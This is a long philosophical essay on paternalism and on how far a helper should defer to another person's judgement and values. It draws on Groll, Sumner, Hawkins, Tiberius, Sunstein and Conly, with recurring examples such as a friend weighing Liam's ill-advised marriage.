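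Carl's refusal can affect what is good for him in two ways. First, forcing an operation on a frightened man may do him more harm than the tube does him good, especially where a treatment needs his continuing cooperation, as dialysis does. Groll takes this to be uncontroversial. He also suggests, more tentatively, that shaping one's own life is part of living well even for some people who cannot make medical decisions. A man who cannot weigh surgical risks might still have enough of an idea of how his life should go that living by it is good for him. If so, we cannot fully judge whether the tube is best for Carl while leaving aside what he wants.

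Unlike Mill's argument, this one does not depend on the person knowing best. If I know that a claim is false, even an expert's assurance that it is true gives me no reason to believe it. But I can have reason to comply with your demand even if I know that complying will do no good. So even if a friend proves Liam wrong about himself, Liam still has the right to decide whether he gets married.

Groll then changes Bob's case so that the doctor does not operate, because Bob does not want her to. But she reaches this decision by treating his wish as one weighty component of his good, and she tells him that she has decided against the surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob can fairly reply that it was not her decision to make. She has disrespected him even though she did what he wanted because he wanted it. The disrespect would have been visible if the tube's expected benefit had been slightly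 greater, because the same reasoning would then have led her to operate.

Liam could have the same complaint. Suppose he plans to marry abroad and his father, who disapproves, has locked his passport in a desk. The father later hands it over and says, "I've thought about it, and I'm letting you go, because it obviously means so much to you." Although his father gave it back because of how much he wants to go, Liam would still be right to be angry, because he never needed his father's permission.

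Most definitions of paternalism depend on whether someone acts against a person's will, and by that standard neither the doctor nor the father has done anything paternalistic at the end of the story. Groll proposes a different criterion: one person acts paternalistically towards another when she acts for his good without treating his will as structurally decisive. He supports it with the case of Ernest, whose friend Sabina secretly pays down his debt. It has never occurred to Ernest that anyone might do this, so she is not acting against his will, yet she seems paternalistic. In a variation, Ernest would love her to pay but is too embarrassed to ask, and Sabina pays without considering what he would like, so she does what he wants by luck.

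The criterion has the odd result that Carl's surrogate acts paternalistically whatever she decides, because she considers only his good. Groll accepts this and thinks the label unimportant. But he then has to explain why Bob's doctor acts wrongly and she doesn't.

### Eleanor and Zella

The obvious explanation, which Groll calls the authority account, is that Bob, not Carl, has the right to make the decision. On this account, acting paternalistically toward someone is unjustified when their will grounds an authoritative demand about the matter.

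Groll tests the authority account on the case of Eleanor, who owns a large company and is thinking of banning trans fats from the staff cafeteria, only for her employees' good. She surveys them, and they unanimously oppose the ban, though without any particularly good reasons. She introduces it anyway. Groll expects many people to think this is wrong. He thinks the same ban would be permissible if Eleanor had wanted to save money, or to stop contributing to a way of eating that offended her conscience. The employees have no general right to a cafeteria with trans fats in it. A defender of the authority account therefore has to say that they have a narrower right that Eleanor not make the decision *solely* for their good. Groll restates the account to say that people whose wills are intact have authority over decisions that others would make only for their good.

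Zella also owns a large company. Her employees petition her to ban trans fats for their own good, and she is persuaded and introduces the ban. Groll stipulates that she regards their wishes only as substantially decisive. She thinks she is always permitted to introduce policies that the staff want for their own good, but not that she needs their permission. Her employees' wills are as intact as those of Eleanor's employees. If intact wills carry authority, Zella wrongs her staff just as Eleanor does, but Groll does not believe Zella does anything wrong.

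He therefore prefers what he calls the sound judgement account. On this account, acting paternalistically is impermissible when the helper sets aside the authority of an intact will partly because she expects the other person to fail to use his capacity for sound judgement. Eleanor believes this of her staff and Zella does not. The word "fail" excludes Carl's case, because someone can fail to use a capacity only if he has it, and Carl lacks it. His surrogate can therefore doubt his judgement without disrespecting him.

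This account may not cover the case Groll started with. A doctor might think Bob's reasoning is excellent but believe that the decision about his surgery is hers. If she weighs his wishes, agrees with him and does not operate, she has done nothing impermissible on the sound judgement account, because she does not doubt his judgement. Bob would still object exactly as before. The same is true of a father who approves of the fiancé but thinks the passport is his to grant. Groll partly concedes the point in a note, where he says that the account is less intuitive when the person clearly has a right to make the choice, and that he is unsure whether it replaces the authority account or supplements it. It seems better as a supplement, because Liam's father wrongs him by claiming a decision that isn't his to make, and wrongs him in a second way if he also thinks Liam a fool.

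The authority account has its own difficulty with refusals to help. Bob may refuse surgery, but he cannot necessarily demand it, because the doctor may have reasons for not operating that have nothing to do with him. On this account, though, he can demand that she not refuse simply for his own good. Likewise, a friend could turn down Liam's request for help with the mortgage to protect her savings, but she would wrong him if she did so only because she thought the flat would make him miserable. Kant permits both refusals. He seems closer to the truth, because it is hard to believe that selfishness is the only respectable ground for not helping a friend do himself harm.

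Groll later defended the idea that a competent adult has a right to be the only one who acts only or mainly for his own good. Sheintul calls this the right to self-beneficence. In Groll's example, as Sheintul describes it, Fatima's doctors have warned her that she may lose her hearing within a year if she keeps going to loud concerts without earplugs. She can get to tonight's concert only in her friend Rob's car, and Rob hides his keys because he knows she will take the car whether or not he agrees. Groll thinks that Rob infringes her right because his main reason is to protect her hearing, and that he would not infringe it if he hid the keys to save petrol.

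Sheintul objects that ordinary presents would infringe the same right. Amy knows that her colleague Sam enjoys reading and buys him a book for his birthday, mainly to please him. Even a justified infringement of someone's right normally leaves something to apologise for, but Amy has nothing to apologise for. Groll answers that people usually have implicit authorisation to give presents, but Sheintul finds it implausible that Sam has waived a right merely by being a colleague. Suppose instead that Sam has said he dislikes reading and does not want a book, and Amy gives him one in the hope of converting him. According to Sheintul, Amy then wrongs him by ignoring a decision that was his. Sheintul proposes that if paternalism infringes any right, it is a right against others taking over matters within a person's legitimate control, though she does not commit herself to there being such a right.

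Her proposal works better for Sam's birthday than for Rob's keys. Sheintul says that Rob interferes with Fatima's choice about whether to risk her hearing, which is hers to make. A defender of Rob could reply that he has only kept hold of his property, since he gets to decide whether anyone drives his car. The guest list and the passport are easier cases because the interfering relative takes control of something that belongs to Liam.

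### When the person is about to choose badly

Groll leaves one question open. It is easy to see what is wrong with interfering when the helper has no good grounds for doubting the other person's judgement, but often she has excellent grounds. Bob, for example, is making a mistake that will kill him. If only his own well-being is at stake, why should a capacity for sound judgement that he is not using make it wrong to save him? Groll says only that an answer would require an account of what is valuable about autonomy.

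On Cholbi's account, to respect a person is to honour a boundary between that person's agency and one's own. The ability to set ends and act on them is by its nature one that people can exercise well or badly, so respecting it only when it works perfectly would not be respecting it at all. Cholbi borrows from Ian Carter the idea that respect involves declining to look behind the exterior that people present as moral agents. Someone may be unable to avoid noticing that a friend reasons poorly, but he does not treat this as a reason when deciding how to treat the friend. Cholbi compares this to a judge's duty to set aside hearsay even though it may well be true. When someone falls below a minimum of rational competence, however, respecting his agency gives way to protecting or restoring it, as with Carl.

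This describes well what respect requires, and it explains why the requirement doesn't lapse each time a person makes a mistake. But it is an incomplete answer to Groll, because someone who thinks that Bob's life matters more than the boundary can accept all of it and still ask why the boundary should take priority. Cholbi holds that paternalism is presumptively wrong but that a large enough benefit can justify it. A person's good therefore seems able to outweigh Cholbi's boundary, whereas Groll's authority over one's own affairs excludes appeals to that good.

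Carter's restraint also fits strangers better than friends. An official who registers marriages should not assess whether Liam thinks clearly about men. A friend of twenty years can hardly avoid doing so, and Liam may want her to. He might ask her opinion because she knows the mistakes he tends to make. She can respect him by telling him what she sees and not acting on it behind his back.

Cholbi offers helpers an account of why some interventions are worse than others. He divides rational agency into the powers to recognise ends as worth considering, to weigh them against one another, and to carry out the ones chosen. In his example, one person wants to keep another from drinking. She could try to prevent him from ever learning about alcohol, exaggerate its dangers, or, once he has decided not to drink, lie to him about an invitation to a bar. Cholbi thinks that suppressing the option is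 the most objectionable, because it shows the deepest mistrust and takes over the most of what makes him the particular agent he is. The lie about the invitation is the least objectionable, because she accepts the end he has chosen and doubts only his ability to stick to it.

This view distinguishes two lies a friend might tell for Liam's sake. A friend who invents an affair to put him off his fiancé distorts his thinking about whether to marry. If Liam has already decided to postpone the wedding but keeps losing his nerve, a friend who tells the caterers that he is ill is at least helping him do what he has resolved to do. Cholbi would count both lies as paternalistic, but the second as easier to justify. He allows that other features of an act can reverse this ranking. Tying someone to a chair to keep him from a dessert may be worse overall than misleading him about how it tastes, although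 the lie interferes with a more central power.

### Sharing someone's ends

Some philosophers think that love itself has the structure of respect, though respect can seem cold between friends. Stern and Watts, in *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, describe David Velleman's Kantian view that love is an attitude towards the person loved and has no aim, so loving someone is distinct from seeking his good. They list Kyla Ebels-Duggan among others who separate the two. In *Against Beneficence* she holds that love means sharing the other person's ends. Someone who shares Liam's ends takes up what he is trying to do, whereas someone who sees herself as his benefactor asks what would be good for him and works towards it, and he could easily become the object of her project.

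On this view, Liam's friend can still question the wedding, even though sharing his end might seem to require her to want it too and to set aside a benefactor's doubts about whether it will make him happy. Sharing an end also gives her a say in how to pursue it. People restoring a boat together can argue about the keel, and each would let the other down by keeping quiet about rot. If the friend has taken up Liam's aim of a marriage that lasts, the fiancé's record of leaving people is her concern too, and she can raise it as a partner in the plan.

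The view runs into trouble when Liam's ends conflict, or when she can't take up one of them. He also wants to keep his old friends, and the fiancé is driving them away, so she has to choose which end to support or press him to choose. If she finds the fiancé cruel, she may be unable to want the marriage, whatever love requires. Kant's permission to decline lets her stay out of the wedding without working against it, and go on sharing the rest of Liam's life. The case is harder when a friend's chosen end is ruinous and the friend has few others left to share. Sharing ends then gives very little guidance, and a concern for the friend's good, which the view was meant to replace, seems to keep people from walking away.

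### Having the final say and living by one's own values

Enoch (2022), in *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, assumes, as many others do, that a life is better, other things being equal, when the person's own values and choices have largely shaped it. He distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty, which is having the final say over one's affairs, from autonomy as non-alienation, which is living by one's own deep commitments, so that one's life is not foreign to oneself.

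Sovereignty and non-alienation usually go together, since people left to decide for themselves tend to decide by what they care about, but in Liam's case they may conflict. Suppose he agreed to the marriage mainly to placate a controlling man, and he will lose the friendships and the teaching he values most if he goes through with it. His sovereignty is intact because he made the decision, but the resulting life will be alien to him. A friend who broke up the engagement by a trick might leave him with a life more truly his own, but she would violate his sovereignty. If non-alienation were all that mattered, she would have little to apologise for. Yet Liam would have a serious grievance on discovering the trick, even if he was by then glad to be single, which is good evidence that sovereignty matters separately.

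The fiancé's behaviour complicates the case for deference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as living by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that are not the product of manipulative or distorting outside forces. If the fiancé has manipulated Liam for long enough, a friend who accepts the engagement out of deference to Liam may be deferring to the fiancé instead. But it doesn't follow that she may decide in Liam's place, because that would only replace the fiancé's control with hers. She can try to give Liam room to decide, with a weekend away from the fiancé or an evening with people who knew Liam before the relationship.

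Enoch's distinction also shows how far the argument from respect supports a presumption in favour of a person's *values*. Sovereignty explains why Liam has the last word on his marriage, and why he keeps it even when his judgement is poor. But much of what friends do for one another does not override anyone's decisions. When his friend is deciding whether to tell him about a job abroad, which old friend to invite to dinner, or what to say when he asks her opinion, his authority over his own affairs leaves her free to choose. She could fully respect that authority while relying entirely on her own idea of a good life. The objection to her doing so is that a life goes better when the person's own values shape it, but this is a claim about Liam's good, which his right to decide does not establish.

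## The argument that a person's values help determine what is good for them

This argument holds that what is good for a person depends partly on what they value. Suppose an aunt gives each of her two nephews a piano. One plays his every evening, and the other, who has never cared for music, pays to keep his in storage. Only the first is better off. The most likely explanation is that a piano is good for someone partly because of what he cares about. If so, the aunt made a mistake that neither of the previous arguments describes. She may have known that her nephew disliked music, and she made no decision for him, but she was wrong to think a piano would be good for him anyway.

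The arguments from self-knowledge and respect would not apply to a guardian who knew everything about her ward and had full authority over his affairs, since she would have nothing to ask him and no orders to obey. But his values would still be part of what she was trying to promote. The argument from what is good for a person also applies to the uncle who thinks Liam's values are worthless. If those values help make things good for Liam, his uncle can benefit him only by luck while ignoring them.

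Philosophers call a theory of well-being subjective when it makes a person's good depend on her own attitudes, and objective when it does not. Tiberius thinks both kinds have a problem. If well-being is simply getting what one wants, it is hard to say why anyone should aim at it, since some people want nothing but money and power. If it consists of items on a list, such as friendship and knowledge, someone who cares about neither has no obvious reason to pursue it. Sumner and Tiberius both look for a position in between, which starts from the person's attitudes and corrects them. The method of correction matters, because a helper who could correct any value she disliked would not be deferring to the person's values at all.

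### Sumner's informed and autonomous judge

The philosopher L. W. Sumner argued in a 1996 book that well-being is authentic happiness. By happiness he means a stable attitude rather than a mood, in which a person judges that her life meets her own standards and feels it to be rewarding. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, quotes Sumner's claim that when a person endorses her life in this way and sees it clearly, "the individual is sovereign over her well-being". Her endorsement has this authority if it is informed and autonomous.

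The usual example for the information condition is a businessman who dies believing that his family loves him, his town respects him and his firm is sound. In fact his wife is unfaithful, his children are nice to him so that they can borrow the car, his neighbours want his donations, and his partner is embezzling from the firm. Sumner asks whether learning more about the parts of life that matter to him would change the man's assessment of his life. If he would call his life a farce on learning the truth, he was not doing well, however he felt. But if he would say that it was a great life even though they cheated him, he was doing well. Sumner thinks that no reaction is the correct one and that the choice "is surely up to us", so other people can give the businessman the facts but can't decide for him how well his life went.

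Petersen points out that a person's verdict on their own life can change. Someone might learn the truth at sixty and call those years wasted, then decide at seventy, with no new facts but different values, that they were good years after all. Both assessments are informed, and Sumner does not say which one counts. Another of Petersen's cases seems less damaging to Sumner's view. A stranger points a toy gun at you, which you believe is real, counts to ten and walks away. Petersen thinks Sumner must deny that you were badly off during the count, because you were misinformed. But if the test is how you would judge those ten seconds once you knew the gun was a toy, most people would still call them among the worst of their lives.

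The autonomy condition deals with people such as the contented slave, whose satisfaction is a product of indoctrination or exploitation. Sumner says that they never had the opportunity to form values of their own, not that their values are objectively mistaken. He takes a person's own assessment as authoritative unless something suggests that she is misinformed or that others have manipulated her. Either finding would defeat the presumption in favor of her assessment by removing the reason to trust it, without showing that the assessment is false.

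### Values that come from a person's own psychology

Sumner uses a test devised by John Christman to decide which values are a person's own. Under this test, a value is not her own if she would have resisted acquiring it had she been paying attention to how she was acquiring it. Jennifer Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* (2008), doubts that the test works even in the cases it was designed for. A girl whose loving parents send her to a school that teaches female subservience may pay attention to the whole process and not resist, because she trusts them. She would find one-sided teaching suspicious only if she already valued open inquiry.

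Hawkins's main objection is that the test looks for the problem in how other people shaped someone, when it may lie in the person's own psychology. One of her two examples from novels is Celie, in Alice Walker's *The Color Purple*, whose husband beats her and tells her for years that she is stupid and ugly. She stays long after she could have left. With full information, she would know that she is a gifted seamstress and that people could love her. Hawkins doubts that this would be enough, because a person's sense of their own worth is partly a feeling, and feelings do not always follow beliefs. Very talented people with low self-esteem spend years in therapy despite the evidence of their success.

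Still, Celie's husband caused her low opinion of herself, and she might have resisted it if she had seen what he was doing. So Hawkins turns to Quoyle, from Annie Proulx's *The Shipping News*, who adores a wife who steals from him and flaunts her lovers. Hawkins rewrites his childhood to remove the abuse. Her Quoyle is born with a trait that psychiatrists call rejection-sensitivity, so rude remarks and cold looks hurt him more than they hurt other people. His parents admire good-looking, assertive men, and he is shy and awkward. Because he badly wants to avoid their disapproval, he adopts their standards, which he is bound to fall short of. Each failure lowers his opinion of himself until he expects nothing better than the wife he has.

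Nobody oppressed this Quoyle, and someone without the trait could have grown up unharmed in the same house. His own nature explains much of his self-contempt, so it is hard to call it alien to him. He isn't mentally ill, and learning that some people like shy men will not help him now. He passes Sumner's tests, which would make him the authority on whether life with this woman is going well.

Sumner could add a condition that the judge must have enough self-esteem. But Hawkins thinks that people decide how much is enough by looking at someone's choices and asking whether they are bad for him, so the condition would bring in the outside judgement about good lives that Sumner wants to avoid. She concludes that theorists like Sumner can keep the idea that a life is good for someone only if he finds it good in living it, but should drop the idea that he must be able to see, from his current point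 of view, that his life is bad. In the novel, Quoyle ends up in Newfoundland with friends and a newspaper column that he writes well. That life is good for him because he finds it so, even though the earlier Quoyle could not have seen its value.

Unlike a reader of the novel, a friend of the earlier Quoyle does not know how his story ends. Nor can she work out what is good for him by asking which lives would seem good to him from the inside, because life in a cult might seem good too, once he had a cult member's values. Hawkins treats seeming good from the inside as a requirement for a good life, which rules out some lives but does not determine which of the others is best for him. Her verdict on Quoyle is persuasive because he is doing so badly by standards he already has. He longs for love, and his wife does not love him. A friend could start from that unmet longing without any theory about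 self-esteem.

### Value fulfilment

Tiberius's theory has this sort of starting point. She bases well-being on values, by which she means lasting patterns of feeling, motivation and judgement, rather than on desires or satisfactions. She does so partly because people expect to have reasons for their values, so it makes sense to ask whether someone is right to have them.

On Tiberius's account, to fulfil a value a person has to succeed by its standards and go on caring about it. Success doesn't depend on the person's beliefs, so a man who values being a good father and wrongly thinks he is one has not fulfilled that value. Tiberius can therefore say that the deceived businessman was doing badly without asking what he would have said if he had found out. Because the person must also go on caring, a lawyer who makes partner after she has stopped caring about the law gains much less than she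 would have ten years earlier, when she still cared.

Because the theory counts all of a person's values together, the best life seldom comes from pursuing one value as far as possible. Tiberius imagines a man who cares mainly about his work and his family and never has enough time for both. Leaving his family probably wouldn't help his work much, because he would tire, his health would suffer, and he would enjoy what he did less. Tiberius also denies that anyone has a single best life. A young person might do about equally well as a teacher, a doctor or a baker. After twenty years as a lawyer, the same person has different options, and medical school is no longer as good a choice as it once was.

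In Tiberius's account, only appropriate values count towards a person's good. In 2014 she described these as values that suit the person's emotions, that the person can realise together, and that the person sees as making their life go well. Her 2018 book also requires that the person endorse them on reflection, according to the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Neither version requires that what the person values be worthwhile, but both give Tiberius grounds to criticise the values of someone with anorexia. Thinness competes with health, which most people with the illness also care about, and with staying alive, which is necessary for fulfilling any value.

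The theory gives a helper two kinds of norms, one of which concerns the person's values. A helper should find out what matters most to the person, how well she is doing by those standards, and whether the way her life is going will serve her values in the long run. Tiberius, in *Books & Papers*, adds that the helper should attend to what people themselves count as success. Two men may both value being a good father, but one may take this to mean providing for his children and the other being there at bedtime. A manager who offers both men overtime helps the first be the father he wants to be but makes it harder for the second.

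The remaining norms concern the helper's position. Tiberius recommends habits of humility, because people tend to think they know what is good for others without understanding what it is like to be them. Knowing the person is not enough. Divorced partners may know each other better than anyone else, but neither can assume that the other means well. Many parents mean well but still see the child they raised instead of the adult. Even accurate criticism can do harm, since people stop confiding in a friend who criticises too much. People also usually get some pleasure and pride from living up to a poor value, and a helper who discouraged that value would take these away.

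When a helper knows little about someone, Tiberius advises her to go by what almost everyone values, such as health, friendship and security. Someone sending medicine to strangers after a flood needn't ask them about their values. In practice this is close to working from an objective list, and Tiberius thinks it gives a helper much of the guidance she needs. Her theory and objective-list theories disagree about what is good for a person who doesn't care about something on the list.

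### The contented grass-counter

The standard example of such a person, which goes back to John Rawls, is someone who spends most of her time counting blades of grass. She is happy and values nothing more than this. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds it hard to believe that her life could be going well for her.

People who share that reaction usually object to her counting grass. Someone who thinks well-being consists in fulfilling human nature will say that she is wasting her abilities, and a defender of an objective list will say that she has no friends and learns nothing of interest. Both can say this while knowing almost nothing about her. She can reply, without contradicting herself, that she doesn't care about any of these things.

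A critic who works from within the grass-counter's values has to find out more about her. Perhaps she also loves her brother, and has missed his last three visits in order to count. Perhaps she has caught pneumonia from kneeling in wet grass, in which case she should look after her health, if only so that she can go on counting. She may be secretly relieved when it snows, which would suggest that counting doesn't suit her and that she keeps it up out of anxiety. Or she may believe that a scientist uses her totals, and would lose interest if she learned that nobody does. In each case the critic's argument rests on something the grass-counter cares about, feels or believes, so she can check it for herself.

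If the grass-counter has no brother, is in excellent health, loves the work, knows that nobody will ever use the totals, and endorses her life after careful thought, the critic has almost no objection left. Tiberius concedes that under certain conditions such a life could go well. Tiberius's standard is the most value fulfilment a person could have, given their personality and surroundings, so a friend can still ask whether the grass-counter could come to care about other things as well. But it isn't clear why ten values would add up to more fulfilment than one that absorbs her completely. Someone who insists that they would seems to be relying on a judgement from outside her own values, that a varied life is better.

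At most, the example shows that a person's values are not the whole of what is good for her. The argument for deference survives this concession, because it needs her values only to be part of what is good for her. The outside critic also finds it hard to help her without drawing on her values. If he drags her to dinner parties that she finds pointless, she will not gain friends, because friendship involves caring about the other person. He has to get her to care about people first, and for that he needs some idea of what already moves her. Nearly all the people a helper actually knows will also have someone they already care about, such as a brother.

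### Depression and self-sacrifice

The reviewer's objection about depression concerns a person who values nothing. Her life is plainly going badly, but if things are good or bad for her only through her values, nothing seems to make it bad. The reviewer suggests that it goes badly because people have an emotional need to care about something, and hers is unmet. That explanation is plausible, but it appeals to a fact about her that does not depend on what she values.

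Theories that identify well-being with satisfied desires have a similar problem. *Desire Satisfaction Theories and the Problem of Depression* (2020) observes that people with clinical depression desire almost nothing and get nearly all of the little they desire, so such theories seem to count them as fairly well off. Tiberius and DeYoung (2022), in *Pain, Depression, and Goal-Fulfillment Theories of Ill-Being*, explain the badness of pain and nausea by people's aversions to them. They acknowledge that a person with no goals at all poses a different problem, but they think a psychologically informed theory can solve it too.

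The difficulty is smaller for a helper when the depression is temporary. Tiberius assesses lives over time, and a friend who has stopped caring about anything had values before his depression and will probably have them again. Helping him recover serves those values even if he doesn't care about them now. Someone who has never cared about anything is a harder case. With no earlier values to go by, a helper would have to rely on general human needs, and would be justified in doing so.

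Self-sacrifice raises the opposite problem, because a person's values can seem to lead her away from her own good. Dahlia, in Tiberius's example, gives all her time and money to fighting climate change and neglects everything else she values. She seems to be sacrificing her well-being, but if her well-being consists in fulfilling her values, and she puts this value first, it is unclear what she has given up. Tiberius answers that Dahlia gives up fulfilment of her values over her whole life for what matters most to her at the moment.

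The reviewer is not convinced. Someone who sacrifices herself knows that she will be worse off and does it for something she thinks more important, unlike someone who harms herself through ignorance or weakness of will. On Tiberius's theory, a person who sees that all her values together favour one course and takes another seems merely irrational. Dahlia might also be unable to live with herself if she did anything else, in which case the campaign may give her the most fulfilling life open to her.

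The objection matters to anyone who wants to do something for Dahlia. If fulfilling any of her values benefits her, a donation to the campaign is as much a present to her as a week's holiday. That seems wrong, at least in some cases. Tiberius draws a helpful distinction elsewhere, in summarising a 2015 paper on public policy written with Daniel Haybron. The paper concerns what they call personal welfare values, the values that people see as bearing on their own well-being. If Dahlia says that the campaign has nothing to do with how her own life is going, a friend who wants to help *her* should offer the holiday, and can support the campaign separately. If she says that she would count her life a failure without the campaign, the donation does benefit her, and it is much less clear that she is sacrificing herself. The reviewer's question about rationality remains open, but a friend can choose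 a present without answering it.

### Whether deference to improved values is still deference

Sumner, Hawkins and Tiberius all allow that a person's good may differ from what she now thinks it is. The University of Oxford's *Benefitting Friends and Idealized Theories of Well-Being* records a 2013 talk in which Tiberius discusses the danger that, if a person's good depends on an ideal version of her, benefiting her might mean ignoring her own view of what is good for her. Yet her friends may not know that ideal version better than she does, and acting against her preferences can itself harm her.

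The danger grows as the ideal person becomes less like the actual one. Some philosophers define a person's good as what she would want if she were fully informed and rational. But someone who knew what every possible life is like might care about nothing the actual person cares about, and it would be odd to call following those wishes deference to the actual person. Tiberius avoids such norms and asks the helper to compare a person's current values with a life in which that person succeeds, over the long term, by the standards of what that person cares about.

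A friend may suggest that the would-be novelist Jane try another art for the sake of creativity, or that the grass-counter give up an afternoon for her brother. The friend is still deferring to their values, because each already has the value that supports the change. Having children, by contrast, can give people new values. Many childless people have good lives ahead of them without children, but Tiberius says that people's values change profoundly when they become parents, so that almost every good life then open to them is one in which their children flourish. A mother who presses her daughter to have a baby may therefore be right that the daughter would be glad afterwards, but the gladness would come from a value that the daughter doesn't have and that the baby would give her. Anyone who succeeds in changing a person's values can expect her approval later, so her approval is poor evidence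 that the change was an improvement.

A helper can check herself by asking whether she could explain the correction to the person in terms he already accepts. But Hawkins shows that some people would not accept even a correct one. Quoyle might agree that he wants love and that his wife doesn't love him, and still think he deserves no better. In the novel, his opinion of himself changes through experience rather than argument. After his wife dies, he agrees to move at his aunt's urging, and in his new home he discovers that he is good at something. When someone can't accept a correction, changing his opportunities with his consent is much closer to deference than acting on the values he ought to have.

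As for who may say what the improved values are, Tiberius holds that nobody, including the person herself, knows perfectly what a good life for her would be. The person usually knows more about how a proposed change would feel. A friend may notice a conflict that she has missed, but noticing it is not enough to know how to resolve it. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a strong-willed ascetic who lives by her judgement and suppresses the feelings that conflict with it. Two friends could take opposite sides, each claiming to defer to her while backing the side he prefers. They would do better to describe the conflict to her and let her decide which side to revise.

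Officials cannot know each citizen's values in as much detail as a friend can. Haybron and Tiberius argued in 2015 that, out of respect for persons, public policy on well-being should not assume any theory of well-being, including a subjective one. They think governments should promote what the people concerned see as good for them, which means pleasure for hedonists and excellence for Aristotelians. Tiberius thinks that people's values may need improving, but she would not let a government decide what the improved values are.

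## The case for letting the helper's judgement prevail

Haybron and Tiberius want officials to let people decide for themselves what makes their lives good. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would sometimes let officials decide for them, and other writers would give a helper's judgement even more weight.

### A presumption that yields to welfare

Sunstein holds that regulators should presume that choices mainly affecting the chooser serve the chooser's welfare, provided that the chooser is adequately informed and sufficiently free of behavioural biases. Behavioural biases are regular errors of judgement, such as giving too much weight to the present or expecting things to turn out better than they will. He also holds that regulators may set aside even an informed and unbiased choice if it makes the person's life go worse.

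In most of Sunstein's examples, an official who steps in can appeal to what the person already wants. A woman buying a car wants to reverse safely but turns down a $75 safety package with a rear-view camera. Another woman qualifies for a tax credit and wants the money, but has long been meaning to apply next month. Sunstein calls intervening in such cases means paternalism, as opposed to ends paternalism, which disputes people's goals. He compares means paternalism to a GPS device, which gives directions to a destination the driver has chosen.

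The economist B. Douglas Bernheim tries to exempt people's ultimate goals from dispute. He accepts that people choose the wrong means, but holds that when an analyst objects to what someone cares about for its own sake, the two have different opinions about the good life and nothing makes the analyst's superior. In his example, Norma prefers apples but picks a red box that turns out to contain a pear. On his view, an analyst can say that she was wrong about the box but not that she is wrong to prefer apples.

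Sunstein replies that hardly anyone wants apples for their own sake. Norma presumably thinks they taste better or are healthier, and she could be wrong about both. A tasty snack is a means to a pleasant afternoon, which is a means to a good life. If a good life is Norma's only real end, everything else she wants is a means to it, and an official can overrule nearly all her choices while claiming to respect her ends. Sunstein calls this the level of abstraction problem.

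Liam's friend faces the same problem. If she describes his goal as a lasting marriage, the fiancé becomes a means to it, and if she describes it as a good life, the marriage becomes a means too. She should not just pick the description that gives her the most freedom to override his choice. She can check a description by asking what Liam would count as a loss. Norma would happily swap one apple for another, but a man in love would not feel that he had got what he wanted if a better husband turned up.

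Sunstein's second claim openly challenges people's ends. Some people's choices lead to early death or serious illness, and what they gain may not come close to making up for it on any plausible account of welfare. He suggests that a painful, brutal or short life can be objectively bad even for someone who prefers it. But he thinks the range of good lives is very wide, so officials should hesitate a great deal before rejecting an informed person's ends. He doesn't rely on one theory of welfare. Theories based on pleasure cannot explain a tennis player who gets little fun from tennis but wants to see how good she can become. Theories based on preference pay too little attention to people's mistakes, and objective theories pay too little attention to how much people differ. He hopes that people who disagree about welfare can still agree on the presumption.

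Sunstein's presumption is weaker than it looks, because it applies only to the extent that the chooser is informed and unbiased. An ordinary presumption stands until someone defeats it, but a friend who thinks Liam is biased can treat Sunstein's as not applying, without having to defeat it. Sunstein also remarks that if people are choosing wrongly, the explanation is probably a lack of information or some bias, even one that nobody can identify. A friend who accepted this could conclude that Liam is biased because she believes the marriage is a mistake, and then disregard his choice with no evidence of bias beyond her own opinion.

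His practical advice is better. He tells regulators to find out what people choose when they are informed, when they choose actively instead of by default, when they are free of a particular bias, and when they consider everything relevant. Researchers can give car buyers clear figures on fuel costs and see what they buy. Liam's friend can similarly tell him what she knows about the fiancé's earlier partners. If he still wants the marriage, she can no longer blame his choice on ignorance of that history. She would then have to show some other error, or argue that he is knowingly choosing a bad life, which is much harder.

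### Choices that change the chooser

Sunstein's usual test for an intervention is whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". This test runs into trouble when a choice involves what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience. Such experiences, like falling in love for the first time, teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change their core preferences and aims (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Transformative Experience*). *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) concludes that the test gives no single answer in these cases, because people might be happy with their choice either way.

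Becoming a parent, which Tiberius says changes people's values profoundly, is a choice of this kind. Liam will probably be glad if he adopts a child, but he may be equally glad if he throws himself into his teaching instead. Paul and Sunstein think that comparing welfare directly might settle such cases, though they acknowledge serious doubts about whether such different lives have a common measure.

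The indeterminacy doesn't entitle the friend to decide for Liam. She loses an argument as much as he does, since she can't justify pushing him towards adoption by saying that he will thank her. If both lives would be good by the standards he would then have, little is lost by letting him choose. The test also still rules out some options, such as adopting if Liam would regret it and would have been content without a child.

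### Forcing people to reach their own goals

The philosopher Sarah Conly defends coercion outright in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She imagines a man about to drink antifreeze that he mistakes for a sports drink. She would grab his arm, even if he had heard her warning and did not believe it. She thinks many everyday situations are essentially the same, because people do themselves grave harm through errors in thinking. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, require people to save more and limit how much they can borrow.

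Conly finds milder measures too weak. Education fails because people often only "sort of know" the facts, as smokers do. Higher prices help, but about 20 per cent of American adults still smoked when she was writing, and she thinks most of them probably wished they didn't. She also thinks no one has found a natural line between informed and uninformed choices, or between making an action very expensive and making it illegal. So she judges each case by its costs and benefits, and the costs include enforcement, the risk of abuse and people's resentment at being bossed about.

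Conly puts no area of life off limits to interference in principle, but she allows it only to help people achieve their own ends. She rejects what she calls perfectionism, the view that governments should make people live objectively valuable lives. A paternalist who held that view, she says, might make everyone attend early volleyball, art lessons and philosophy class, however much they hated it.

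As a result, Conly defers more to people's values than Sunstein does, although she is far more willing to use force. Unlike her, he would let an official reject a person's informed ends in extreme cases. She gives up the presumption that people's *choices* serve their values, but keeps their values as the standard. She later told critics that she had left alcohol alone because many people greatly value drinking and seem to care more about it than about its usually modest effects on their health. She said she would drop her opposition to smoking if smokers turned out to really prefer smoking to being healthy.

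Conly also does not want individuals to "roam the planet" interfering with one another. She would leave interference to elected governments, because nobody checks a private person's judgement before that person acts on it. Her argument therefore does not support a friend who hides Liam's passport.

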